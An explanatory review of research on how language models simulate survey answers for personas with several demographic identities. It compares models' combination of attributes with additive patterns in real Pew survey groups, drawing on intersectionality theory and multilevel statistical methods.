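# How language models combine several demographic identities in one persona

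## What it means to combine identities in a persona

A persona prompt tells a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a person with stated attributes or to predict how such people would answer. An attribute is a demographic dimension, such as religion, or a value of that dimension, such as Muslim. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, list four reasons to name an attribute: only someone with that identity can answer the question (what is it like to be a woman in America?); the identity bears on the answer, as in an opinion poll; the task is subjective, as in judging whether a message is offensive; or a company testing a product wants a wider range of reactions. Real people have many attributes at once, so a realistic prompt has to name several. It is an open question whether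 the model's answer reflects all of them and, if so, how they combine.

### Two forms of persona prompt

In one form, the model plays a single respondent. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced this practice as "silicon sampling". The study took thousands of participants in American surveys, turned each one's ideology, party, race, sex, finances and age into a short first-person backstory, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continue the text as that person. For example, a researcher can estimate P(V), the distribution of votes, from P(V|B)P(B), where B stands for the backstories. The survey supplies P(B), the right mix of people. The estimate's accuracy then depends on P(V|B), the model's answer given a backstory, and every backstory combines several attributes.

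Persona prompts vary considerably in wording. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. Some prompts address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some describe a person for the model to think of, and some stage an interview in which the respondent has already stated their race and gender. Prompts can also use a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of a demographic label. Across the five open models they tested, interviews and names led to less stereotyped text and brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups.

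The other form covers a whole group at once. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) instructed models to consider 1,000 hypothetical respondents who match a profile and return only the number who would choose each answer to a survey question, so one call yields a full distribution.

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found that researchers still sent the model one small request at a time in 66 of the 75 preprints they coded. They also simulated the 2,012 Singaporean respondents of the World Values Survey with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. They judged the method "to be used only with great caution" because it came moderately close to the average answers but understated how much people differ.

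Results depend on whether the prompt asks a model to answer as one person or to state how answers are distributed across a group. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and the older model GPT-4o gave an identical answer every time in 57% of cases. Real people who share six attributes do not agree that consistently. Pooled over 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, the one-person answers were 0.46 away from the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single request for the distribution came within 0.22. That request concerned the whole population and named no persona, so it does not show how well a model can describe a combined group such as Black Republicans. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that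 models struggle to sample from their own distributions for demographic groups. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models do better when they state a distribution, though models trained specifically on human behaviour tend to do worse. A claim that models ignore a second attribute therefore needs evidence that the form of the prompt did not cause the result.

### Why the demand is greatest for small groups

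An intersectional cell is all the people who share a given combination of attribute values, such as Black Republicans. A margin is the distribution of answers among everyone who holds a single value, such as all Republicans or all Black respondents, whatever their other attributes. Surveys measure margins well but cells badly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos count roughly thirty Black Republicans in a single wave of a major American panel. If half of those thirty approve of something, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two thirds.

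The number of possible combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. The seven dimensions in their study have 31 values in total, which form 405 possible pairs. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in which finer categories make the simulated group more specific but leave fewer real respondents to compare it with. Models are attractive here because they can simulate a thousand Black Republicans on request, and Argyle and colleagues named Black immigrants and female Republicans among the combinations that researchers might study this way. But the combinations for which simulation would be most useful also have the least evidence to check it against.

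### Crenshaw's claim and the statistical question

The term intersectionality goes back to *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), in which the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw objected to what she called a single-axis framework, which treats race and sex as separate categories. Her first example was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff by seniority. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, though all of them were white. It dismissed the race claim, suggested that the plaintiffs join another suit, and would not consider the two grounds together. Crenshaw concluded that the law protected Black women only as far as their experience coincided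 with that of white women or Black men.

In another of her cases, *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, the court did not let the plaintiff rely on statistics about all women or all Black employees. The plaintiff had to use statistics about Black women alone, and the company employed too few of them to show a pattern. Survey researchers face the same difficulty when few respondents share a combination of identities.

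Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident can be caused by cars from any one direction or from several at once. She argued that Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women and sometimes the same discrimination as Black men. Often they face the combined effects of both, and sometimes they face discrimination specific to Black women. Readers often reduce this argument to her statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

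Intersectionality concerns what institutions do to people and what those people live through. The statistical question is narrower. It asks whether the measured answers of a group defined by several identities (a cell) can be predicted from the answers of the groups defined by each identity alone (its margins). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intersectionality, a framework for thinking about experiences and the systems that create them, from regression, which captures the effects of those experiences on some outcome. A missing interaction term neither proves nor disproves the theory. *Understanding unequal ageing* adds that disadvantages that only add together can still produce large gaps between subgroups, for example in health.

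Studies of language models mostly accept this limit. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) use Crenshaw's phrase to justify comparing a combination of identities with the sum of its parts, but they call the resulting test a working definition and set aside the theory's own definition. That seems right, because Black women could face treatment that nobody else faces and still answer a question about taxes just as one would predict from the separate answers of Black people and of women.

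### How far a group stands from the population

The group shift measures how a group's answers differ from those of the whole population. For each answer option, it is the share of the group choosing that option minus the share of the population choosing it. (Rennard and Xypolopoulos call this "steering", a word that other researchers use for interventions on a model's internal activations.) Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an example from Pew's American Trends Panel, on how much people worry about paying their bills.

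| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| People earning $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Group shift, in points | −22 | +3 | +19 |

Total variation distance turns the bottom row into a single number. One adds up the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the result:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here the distance is half of 22 + 3 + 19, or 22 points. The sum is halved because a person who changes answers leaves one option and joins another, and so would otherwise count twice. This means 22% of the high earners would have to change their answer for the group to match the population. The distances of 0.46 and 0.22 that Jang and colleagues report are on this scale. The distance measures the size of a shift but not its direction, and a simulation can get either wrong. On this question GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model,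 moved high earners in the right direction but two and a half times too far.

### Rules of combination

Suppose that 50% of a population approves of a policy, as do 60% of group A and 70% of group B. These percentages alone don't determine what share of people in both groups approves.

| Rule | Calculation | Approval among people in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 + 10 + 20 | 80% |
| Averaging | (60 + 70) / 2 | 65% |
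| Dominance | one group's figure alone | 60% or 70% |
| Interaction | any departure from addition | anything except 80% |

Under addition both group shifts apply in full. The additive prediction is

p_A + p_B − p_pop

where each p is an answer distribution and p_pop belongs to the whole population. The subtraction is necessary because each margin already contains the population's 50%, and the sum would count it twice. With three attributes one subtracts it two times.

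Averaging produces a compromise that is less distinctive than group B alone. Dominance means that a persona with several attributes behaves as if the prompt had named only one of them, called the retained attribute. An interaction is the difference between the cell and its additive prediction. If the additive prediction is 80% approval, the interaction is +10 points when 90% of the cell approves and −15 when 65% does. By this definition, averaging and dominance are both interactions with a recognisable pattern. When a question has several answer options, averaging and addition shift the answers in the same direction and differ only in how far, so a test that measures only direction cannot distinguish them.

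The 80% is higher than either margin, but that alone doesn't show that the two identities interact. Rahul and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined model that scores people's mental health. It gives a Hindu woman three points more anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man four points more depression. If both effects apply to a Muslim woman, her distance from the Hindu man is five points (the long side of a right triangle with sides of three and four), which is farther than either attribute alone would place her. The attributes still don't interact, because each effect keeps its usual size.

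The additive formula also has weaknesses. If 90% of group A and 80% of group B approved, it would predict 120%, which is impossible. Rennard and Xypolopoulos set any negative share to zero and rescale the rest to total 100%. The prediction also depends on the scale. Adding the effects as log-odds, as logistic regression does, gives about 78% in the main example, so a cell at 78% shows a small interaction on the percentage scale and none on the log-odds scale. And when two attributes tend to occur together, their margins overlap. If A and B were the same people and 60% of them approved, the formula would predict 70% rather than 60%. Rahul and colleagues deal with overlap by fitting all the attributes in one regression, so that each coefficient estimates one attribute's effect with the others held fixed.

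### What a persona should match

A coherent persona answers as the real members of the cell do, whichever rule those people happen to follow, so addition is not correct in itself. If 65% of them approve, and averaging gives 65% while adding gives 80%, the model should average. Argyle and colleagues set a similar standard, algorithmic fidelity, which is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real subpopulations. Addition is still a useful reference point, especially because Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that American survey cells were close to additive, while the models they tested came much closer to dominance.

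The standard also refers to what members say about themselves, which can differ from what others say about them. Wang and colleagues compared free-text answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 people. For some identities, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers to several questions resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than the group's own answers. Those models are old, but the distinction still applies. A model prompted with two attributes could combine outsiders' views of each perfectly and still misrepresent how people with both describe themselves.

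Whether real cells are additive matters when designers use the views of groups to build value targets, which specify what an AI system should value or how it should respond. Crenshaw made a related complaint about policy demands that were drawn from "women's experience" but left out Black women. If real cells are additive, a designer with good data on groups A and B can calculate the 80% approval among people in both groups without polling them. If the attributes interact, someone has to poll them. If the designer instead lets a model supply the missing opinions and the model keeps only one attribute, the target will show 60% or 70% approval for people of whom 80% approve. The mistake would be hard to notice in the overall total, because if the cell is 1% of the population, an error of 20 percentage points within it moves the total by only 0.2 points.

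## How survey answers combine in real people

Judging how well a model combines identities requires knowing how real people's answers combine. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this in 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, conducted between 2017 and 2021. In each wave, between 2,524 and 10,221 Americans were asked 67 to 128 closed questions on subjects such as crime, science, religion and the economy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated the answers of every group of at least 20 respondents who share one, two or three attributes, including 1,355 combinations of three.

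### Addition in the Pew panel

Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared three predictions of the group shift for people with two given demographic identities: the sum of the two identities' separate shifts, the first identity's shift alone, and the second's alone. They did this for each question and each pair of identities with at least 100 respondents, checking which prediction was closest in direction to the real shift, regardless of size. The sum was closest in 44.4% of 236,752 comparisons.

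The contest favours the single attributes, because the sum must come closer than both of them to win. If religion moves answers a lot and gender hardly moves them, the sum points almost the same way as religion alone, and sampling noise determines which comes closer. The researchers therefore simulated a population that was additive by construction, drew samples of the same sizes from it and ran the same contest. Even there, the sum won only 49.3% of the time. Among cells with at least 200 respondents, the sum won 47.8% of the time for real people, against a simulated ceiling of 52.5%.

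Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute the remaining gap of about five points to noise. This explanation is doubtful, because the simulated ceiling already includes sampling noise and the gap barely narrows in the larger cells. Small interactions or overlap between attributes could also produce the gap.

Direction alone cannot distinguish addition from averaging, so the researchers also estimated how much weight each attribute carries in the cell's shift:

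s_AB ≈ α·s_A + β·s_B

Here s_A and s_B are the shifts of the two margins, and s_AB is the shift of the cell. Addition would give weights of 1 and 1, averaging ½ and ½, and dominance 1 and 0. The median weights were both 0.95, so the typical American cell is closer to addition than to averaging or dominance.

These figures describe the typical cell. Interactions in opposite directions could cancel in the totals, and the threshold of 100 respondents leaves out the rarest groups, such as Black Republicans. In a second check, the researchers applied the additive formula to about 336,000 combinations of pair and question, with cells as small as 20 people. The predicted answers differed from the observed ones by an average total variation distance of 0.062.

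Whether 0.062 is good depends on the noise floor, the error that even a perfect prediction would show. For a cell of n respondents it is roughly

½ · √(2/(πn)) · Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the true share choosing option i. On a question with four equally popular options, this comes to about 0.15 for 20 respondents and 0.07 for 100. To measure the noise directly, Rennard and Xypolopoulos split each cell's respondents at random into two halves, which differed by 0.120 on average for pairs. Two halves should differ about twice as much as the full cell differs from the truth, which puts the floor near 0.06. The additive formula was therefore about as accurate as any prediction could be, although part of that accuracy may come from respondents who appear on both sides of the comparison.

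### Why additive groups still grow more distinctive

In the same data, groups defined by more attributes differ more from the population. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this as squared distance, after subtracting the part expected from sampling noise, which would otherwise make small groups look distinctive. The average was 0.0082 for one attribute, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, a 2.5-fold rise. Since these are squares, the distance itself grew by a factor of about 1.6.

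Addition is enough to produce this growth. The squared length of a sum of two shifts is

‖s_A + s_B‖² = ‖s_A‖² + ‖s_B‖² + 2·s_A·s_B

The last term is positive when the two identities shift answers in the same direction and negative when they shift them in opposite directions. On a yes/no question, shifts of +10 and +20 points put people with both identities 30 points from the population average, while shifts of +10 and −10 put them back at the average. If the positive and negative terms roughly balance across many questions, the last term averages out and the squared lengths add up. Three attributes of equal strength would then triple the squared distance. In a comparison of age, race and religion singly with the same three combined, the median growth was 2.9-fold.

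An interaction would show up as extra distance beyond the additive prediction, and the researchers found no extra distance on average. The squared distance of real pairs was 0.0008 below the prediction, which is small compared with 0.0147 for a typical pair.

### Shared respondents and overlapping attributes

Black Republicans are counted among both Black respondents and Republicans, so each group's margin includes some of the answers it is supposed to predict. Suppose 70% of the people who belong to both group A and group B approve of a policy, but by chance 80% of the 100 sampled do. If those 100 make up a quarter of group A's respondents and a tenth of group B's, the error raises A's margin by 2.5 points and B's by 1 point. In a survey of 5,000, it also raises the population figure, which the additive prediction subtracts, by 0.2 points. The prediction therefore moves 3.3 points towards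 the mistaken 80%, which makes addition look more accurate than it is.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested in two ways whether addition benefits from counting a cell's respondents in the margins too. First, they sorted cells by the share of a margin each cell makes up. Among cells of 100 to 200 respondents, addition won 38.6%, 37.9% and 40.6% of contests in the three thirds, so the overlap helped it little. Second, they took the margins from a random half of the respondents and the cell from the other half. The additive prediction then missed by 0.106, while two halves of the same cell differed by 0.134. A stricter benchmark is about 0.095 (0.134 divided by √2), because only one side of the comparison between prediction and cell carries the cell's noise. The margins also have some noise, so an error of 0.106 leaves little for interactions to explain in the average cell.

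Overlap between attributes is a different problem, which separate halves do not solve. Suppose two attributes each raise approval by 20 points and do not interact, so 30% of people with neither attribute approve, 50% with only one, and 70% with both. Half the population has each attribute, but the two may or may not be correlated.

| | Unrelated attributes | Overlapping attributes |
|---|---|---|
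| Share of population with both | 25% | 40% |
| Share with neither | 25% | 40% |
| Approval in the population | 50% | 50% |
| Approval in group A, and in group B | 60% | 66% |
| Additive prediction for people with both | 70% | 82% |
| True approval among people with both | 70% | 70% |

In the overlapping case, adding the margins counts part of each effect twice, so the estimate is 12 points too high. A joint regression would predict 70%.

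Rennard and Xypolopoulos summed raw margins in their test of human answers rather than fitting the attributes jointly. Their paper corrects for double counting elsewhere, but that correction removes a language model's error about the whole population. Their fitted weights are somewhat reassuring. In the overlapping example, the real shift is 20 points and each margin's shift is 16, so equal weights would be 0.63, far below the median fitted weight of 0.95. But the median pools nearly unrelated pairs, such as age and gender, with strongly related ones, such as race and party. The formula could still overshoot for strongly related pairs. The small shortfall in distance they found is in the direction that overlap would produce.

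### Separating additive and interaction effects with MAIHDA

Health researchers can fit the attributes jointly with a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It treats each combination of attributes, called a stratum, as a context that people live in, much as older studies treated schools or neighbourhoods. Evans and colleagues demonstrate it on a measure of blood sugar in 33,000 simulated people. The people fall into 384 strata, which cross two sexes, three racial or ethnic groups and four levels each of education, income and age.

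The first model contains no attributes, only strata:

y_ij = β₀ + u_j + e_ij

The outcome of person i in stratum j equals an overall mean, plus the stratum's departure from that mean, plus the person's departure from the stratum. The model estimates how much people vary between strata (σ_u²) and within them (σ_e²). The share of all variation that lies between strata is

VPC = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²)

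A second model adds one effect for each attribute value and no interaction terms. The departure u_j now measures how far a stratum lies from its additive prediction. If the variance between strata falls from 5 to 0.5, additive effects account for 90% of that variance and interactions for the remaining 10%. In the example from Evans and colleagues, an ordinary regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients, while MAIHDA needs 13, plus one variance that summarises all the interactions.

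MAIHDA copes with small strata by distrusting them. It keeps only a fraction of each stratum's observed departure from the additive prediction:

R_j = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²/n_j)

With an interaction variance of 0.5 and a variance within strata of 95, the method keeps about half of the departure in a stratum of 200 people and only 5% in a stratum of ten. This protects against mistaking noise for an interaction, but it also nearly removes real interactions in tiny groups from the estimates. A finding of additivity is therefore weakest for the groups with the fewest respondents.

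In applications, additive effects usually explain most of the differences between strata, as Evans and colleagues tell users to expect. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, strata accounted for 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider, so most of the variation was among people within the same stratum. Age alone explained 48.4% of the differences between strata, immigration status 17.8%, and income, race and gender between 5% and 6% each.

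Dividing people into more strata does not necessarily reveal larger differences between the strata. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, used a survey of more than 42,000 people on gender-based violence in European research organisations and found no significant relation between the number of strata and the share of variation that lay between them.

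This literature also supports the Pew result, though mostly with health outcomes rather than opinions. Researchers disagree about what the models reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and *Understanding unequal ageing* traces this dispute to an exchange between Lizotte and colleagues and Evans and colleagues. The method is also less reliable for identifying particular strata as exceptions. When Rahul and colleagues ran it on synthetic questionnaire data built without interactions, it flagged at least one false interaction in 73% or more of the datasets.

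### Voting, where some interactions matter

Political scientists estimate opinion in small groups with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). The regression predicts an answer for each cell, meaning each combination of personal attributes and place. Like MAIHDA, it bases estimates for cells with few respondents partly on data from similar cells. Poststratification then weights each cell's estimate by the number of such people in the census. If 30% of a state's adults are in a cell with 60% support and the rest are in a cell with 40% support, the state estimate is 46%, even if the poll oversampled one of the cells.

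The regression can include additive effects alone or interactions as well. In *Deep Interactions with MRP*, Ghitza and Gelman (2013) included many interactions to estimate turnout and vote choice in the 2004 and 2008 American presidential elections for groups defined by several demographic and geographic characteristics at once. According to *Reevaluating machine learning for MRP*, these interactions revealed subtler patterns than traditional methods could, and an MRP model that omits important interactions performs worse.

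*Wanna know what happened in 2016?* (Gelman, 2018) summarises an analysis of YouGov polls in which the gap between men's and women's votes in the 2016 election widened with age. In most states, the gap was also larger among people with little or much education than among those in between. An additive model can't produce either pattern because it gives every age and education group the same gender gap. If the true gap were 4 points among the young and 16 among the old, such a model might assign 10 points to both. It would get the average right but misjudge young women and old women in opposite directions.

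It is clearer that some interactions exist than which ones hold up. In FORRT's catalogue of replications, the page on *Deep Interactions with MRP* lists one preregistered replication, by Lei and colleagues in 2017, with a mixed outcome. The replication found the same general relation between income and voting as earlier work, but the results differed in some states.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos reconcile their result with this work by arguing that deep interactions can matter for predicting individuals while group averages stay close to additive. But Ghitza and Gelman also made estimates for groups. A simpler explanation is that the Pew figures cover national groups rather than groups within states, and are medians and averages over more than a thousand questions, most of them unrelated to elections. So addition can be a good default across those questions and still fail on vote choice.

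### People who rate the safety of chatbots

Developers often pay people to judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and these judgements vary with the rater's background. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups of raters defined by more than one attribute differ in ways that single attributes do not predict. Their DICES data contain 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A pool of 252 raters from the United States and India gave 101,286 ratings of whole conversations, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. Every rater answered 16 to 24 questions about possible harms, and a single answer of "unsafe" made the overall rating unsafe.

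In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, and a majority vote would hide that disagreement.

Homan and colleagues compared two multilevel models. One gave race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection separate effects, and the other also let race interact with each of the rest. The interactions raised the share of variation that these characteristics explain from 28.1% to 29.7%. When the models also accounted for differences between raters and between conversations, both explained 60.4%. The researchers describe the predictive power of the two models as roughly the same.

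Race alone made no clear difference for most groups, but South Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate a conversation "safe", while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate one unsafe. If a panel recruited "Asian women" as one group, these tendencies would cancel out. The South Asian result may partly reflect country, because two of the three phases recruited in both India and the United States and the statistical models don't account for where a rater lives.

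The most striking estimates come from very few people. Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of rating a conversation unsafe when experts considered it benign and a 53% chance when experts considered it extremely harmful. That is a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 points among White raters. But only ten raters were Indigenous, and the category combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous raters with at most a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one.

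In this study, predicting safety judgements from each demographic trait separately works almost as well overall as including intersectional effects, though a few intersectional groups probably differ from those predictions. This is a narrower finding than the abstract's claim that intersectional effects play a significant role. A safety team that wants to know which groups differ would need many more raters per group than this study had, because ten people are enough to show that a group deserves a closer look but not to establish what its members typically think.

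### Experiences that closed questions miss

Average answers to closed questions can be additive even when the experiences behind them are not. If a survey had asked workers at General Motors whether they had lost a job in the past year, the Black women in Crenshaw's first case would have answered yes, like anyone else in the layoff. The survey might have shown an interaction in the rate of job loss, but not the reason for it, which was that the company's past hiring had left these women without seniority.

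A questionnaire also measures only what its writers thought to ask about. Pew's questions have to make sense to all Americans, so they can cover little of the treatment that only one small group encounters. Averaging the answers loses more information, because two groups can choose the same option for different reasons and members of one group can disagree about what a question means. *Differences in mental health inequalities based on university attendance* recounts that researchers traditionally studied intersectionality with qualitative methods. Open interviews let people describe experiences that the answer options don't cover.

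## Simulated answers scored against real intersectional groups

Closed questions miss much of people's experience, but they have definite answers that researchers can check a simulation against. Rennard and Xypolopoulos put the questions from the same 15 Pew waves to eight language models and compared the simulated answers with the real ones, cell by cell. Earlier evaluations mostly scored one attribute at a time, or scored a combined persona only against the combined group. Neither method shows whether a model uses both race and party when its prompt describes a Black Republican.

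### How the simulation worked

Three of the models are from OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5) and two are from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5). The other three are small models whose weights anyone can download (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Each prompt told the model to act as an expert demographic researcher and asked how 1,000 hypothetical respondents with a given profile would answer one survey question.

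The profiles included the average American, single attributes, pairs and, for most models, combinations of three. The main runs produced 15.7 million distributions, and checks brought the total to 21.1 million. Cost limited the larger models' coverage. GPT-4o did not answer for combinations of three, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered only the questions from two waves. Most of the detailed results therefore concern GPT-4o-mini, which covered all 15 waves and profiles of one, two and three attributes.

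### Errors as tracers

The answer to a two-attribute prompt does not reveal how the model arrived at it. A prediction that 60% of Black Republicans approve of something could come from both attributes, from one of them or from neither. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore looked at the models' mistakes. The error for a group g is

e_g = p̂_g − p_g

where p̂_g is the simulated answer distribution and p_g the real one. If a model overstates how many Republicans choose a certain option, it will tend to make the same mistake whenever "Republican" appears in the prompt. The mistake works as a tracer, like dye in a stream. Since real answers are close to additive, a model that combines both attributes should make both mistakes at once, and its error for the pair should resemble the sum of the two single errors. A model that uses only one attribute should reproduce that attribute's error alone.

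The following example uses invented errors, in percentage points.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all | Similarity to the error for people in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Group B | 0 | −10 | +10 | 0.64 |
| Sum of A and B | +10 | −20 | +10 | 0.94 |
| People in both groups | +9 | −11 | +2 | |

The last column shows cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two errors and ignores their size:

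cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The similarity score equals 1 when two errors have the same proportions across the options, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Here group A's error alone is more similar to the pair's error than the sum of the two groups' errors is. Averaging the two errors would give the same proportions as adding them, so a closer match from a single attribute counts against both rules.

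### What a win rate of 78% means

A single attribute beat the sum in 78.4% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, and in 75.3% to 81.2% for the other seven models. The rules favour single attributes, as they do in the comparison for real people, so these figures don't measure how often a model ignored an attribute.

The comparisons are also close. For GPT-4o-mini, the pair's error has a median similarity of 0.96 with the closer of the two single-attribute errors and 0.94 with their sum. Even with the error for an unrelated attribute that the prompt never mentioned, the similarity is 0.84. The first two similarities differ by a median of 0.023, and by 0.01 or less in about a third of cases, so random variation between runs often determines which is higher.

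To find out what win rate to expect, Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial cells in which they knew the truth. They used GPT-4o-mini's measured errors for single attributes to make two versions of each pair. The pair's error was the sum of the two single errors in one version and the larger of the two in the other. They then added a realistic amount of noise, based on how much the answers changed when they ran one survey wave four times.

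On these artificial cells, a single attribute won 40.3% of comparisons when addition was true and 84.3% when dominance was true. Even a model that combined attributes perfectly would therefore lose four comparisons in ten. The position of the observed rate between these two endpoints gives an index:

(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 38.1 / 44.0 = 0.87

On this index, 0 means addition and 1 means dominance. In the researchers' primary version, which uses each model's own noise to set the endpoints, GPT-4o-mini scores 0.86 and the eight models range from 0.83 to 0.95.

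An index of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o-mini keeps one attribute in 86% of cells and adds both correctly in the rest, or that it gives one attribute most of the weight in nearly every cell. The contest results fit both explanations, because a very lopsided mixture has almost the same pattern as one attribute alone. The pair's error was typically 0.95 times as large as the retained attribute's own error, which suggests that even the retained attribute loses a little strength.

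The index is fairly robust to the choice of noise level. Halving the noise leaves it at 0.86, and doubling it lowers the index to 0.74. Small survey samples don't explain the result either, because a single attribute still won 77.3% of comparisons in cells with at least 200 real respondents. The raw win rate falls from 83.9% for questions with two answer options to 52.4% for those with twelve, but the index hardly changes, from 0.84 with three to five options to 0.82 with six to eight. Comparisons on two-option questions are meaningless, because any two errors have either the same pattern or exactly opposite ones, but these questions make up only 0.4% of comparisons.

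### The error that all groups share

The models also misjudge Americans in general. GPT-4o-mini, for example, assigns 5.1% of average Americans to the option "Refused", while only 0.7% of real respondents refuse to answer. This general error is 80% to 100% as large as the error for a pair, and it is part of the error for every group. Adding group A's error to group B's therefore counts it twice. If real people and the model were both exactly additive, the error for the pair would be

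e_AB = e_A + e_B − e_pop

where e_pop is the error for the whole population. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the contest with this corrected sum. A single attribute then won 73.6% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, and the endpoints moved to 35.5% and 83.1%, which gives an index of 0.80. Across the models the corrected index ranges from 0.80 to 0.95, so the result survives, though for GPT-4o-mini it is somewhat weaker.

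The shared error is a bigger problem for another of their findings. They estimated the weight of each attribute's error in the pair's error, as they had done for the shifts of real groups. In real people, the two weights had a median total of 1.83, close to the two that full addition would give. In the models, the median total was 0.98. Rennard and Xypolopoulos infer that a model given two attributes has an "identity budget" of about one. But suppose a model overstates one option by 20 points for everyone, and each attribute changes that error by only a point or two. The errors for group A, group B and people in both groups are all close to 20 points, so the weights must total about one even if the model combines the attributes perfectly.

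The split between the weights is more informative. In the typical comparison, 88% of the weight fell on one attribute. Similar errors can exaggerate this split, so the researchers also looked at comparisons where the two single errors had little in common (similarity between −0.3 and 0.3). In these comparisons, a shared error is less likely to dominate, and a model that fully used both attributes should usually have a total well above one. GPT-4o-mini's median total was still 1.02, with 82% of the weight on one attribute.

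The most convincing evidence comes from a test that removes the model's general error and needs no survey data. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured how far each attribute moved GPT-4o-mini's answers from its own answers for the average American, then checked whether the shift for a pair of attributes resembled the sum of the two single shifts. The sum was the best match in 9.3% of comparisons, while a perfectly additive model with the same noise would have reached 29.7%. For real people in the same groups, the sum was the best match in 44.4% of comparisons, out of an attainable 49.3%.

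### Three attributes

With three attributes, the sum of the three single errors is compared with six alternatives: each single error and the model's error for each pair within the combination. The sum won only 7.8% to 10.0% of comparisons. In artificial cells, it won 67.2% when addition was true and 6.6% when dominance was true. GPT-4o-mini's 7.8% therefore gives an index of (67.2 − 7.8) / (67.2 − 6.6), or 0.98.

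| Model | Two attributes: a single one wins | Index | Three attributes: the full sum wins | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (two waves) | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (two waves) | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.97 |
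| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% | 0.94 |

One of the three pairs came closest in 52% to 66% of comparisons, and a single attribute in about a third. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that a persona with three attributes behaves as if it had one or two. Two may be an overestimate, because the comparison for a pair such as "Black and Republican" uses the model's own error for that pair, which mostly reflects just one of the two attributes. A pair coming closest therefore doesn't prove that two attributes affected the answers.

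The newer models make smaller errors but combine attributes no better. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's error was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's, yet a single attribute won about as often. The comparison used 143 questions from two waves, one about local crime and personal worries and the other about science. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered for combinations of three attributes drawn only from age, gender, race and income. These models could behave differently on political questions, or when religion and party are combined with a third attribute.

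### Whether the prompt causes the pattern

Distributing 1,000 imaginary people is an unusual task, and Jang and colleagues had shown that a model can answer very differently when it plays one person. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore repeated the two-attribute contest with two other methods. In one, the model played 100 individual people per profile, each of whom answered a random tenth of the questions. In the other, the researchers read the probability that the model gave to each option's letter instead of having it write an answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes reading these probabilities and asking the model to state a distribution as the two main ways to obtain probabilities from language models. Across five model families, a single attribute won between 75.3% and 83.4% of comparisons with every method.

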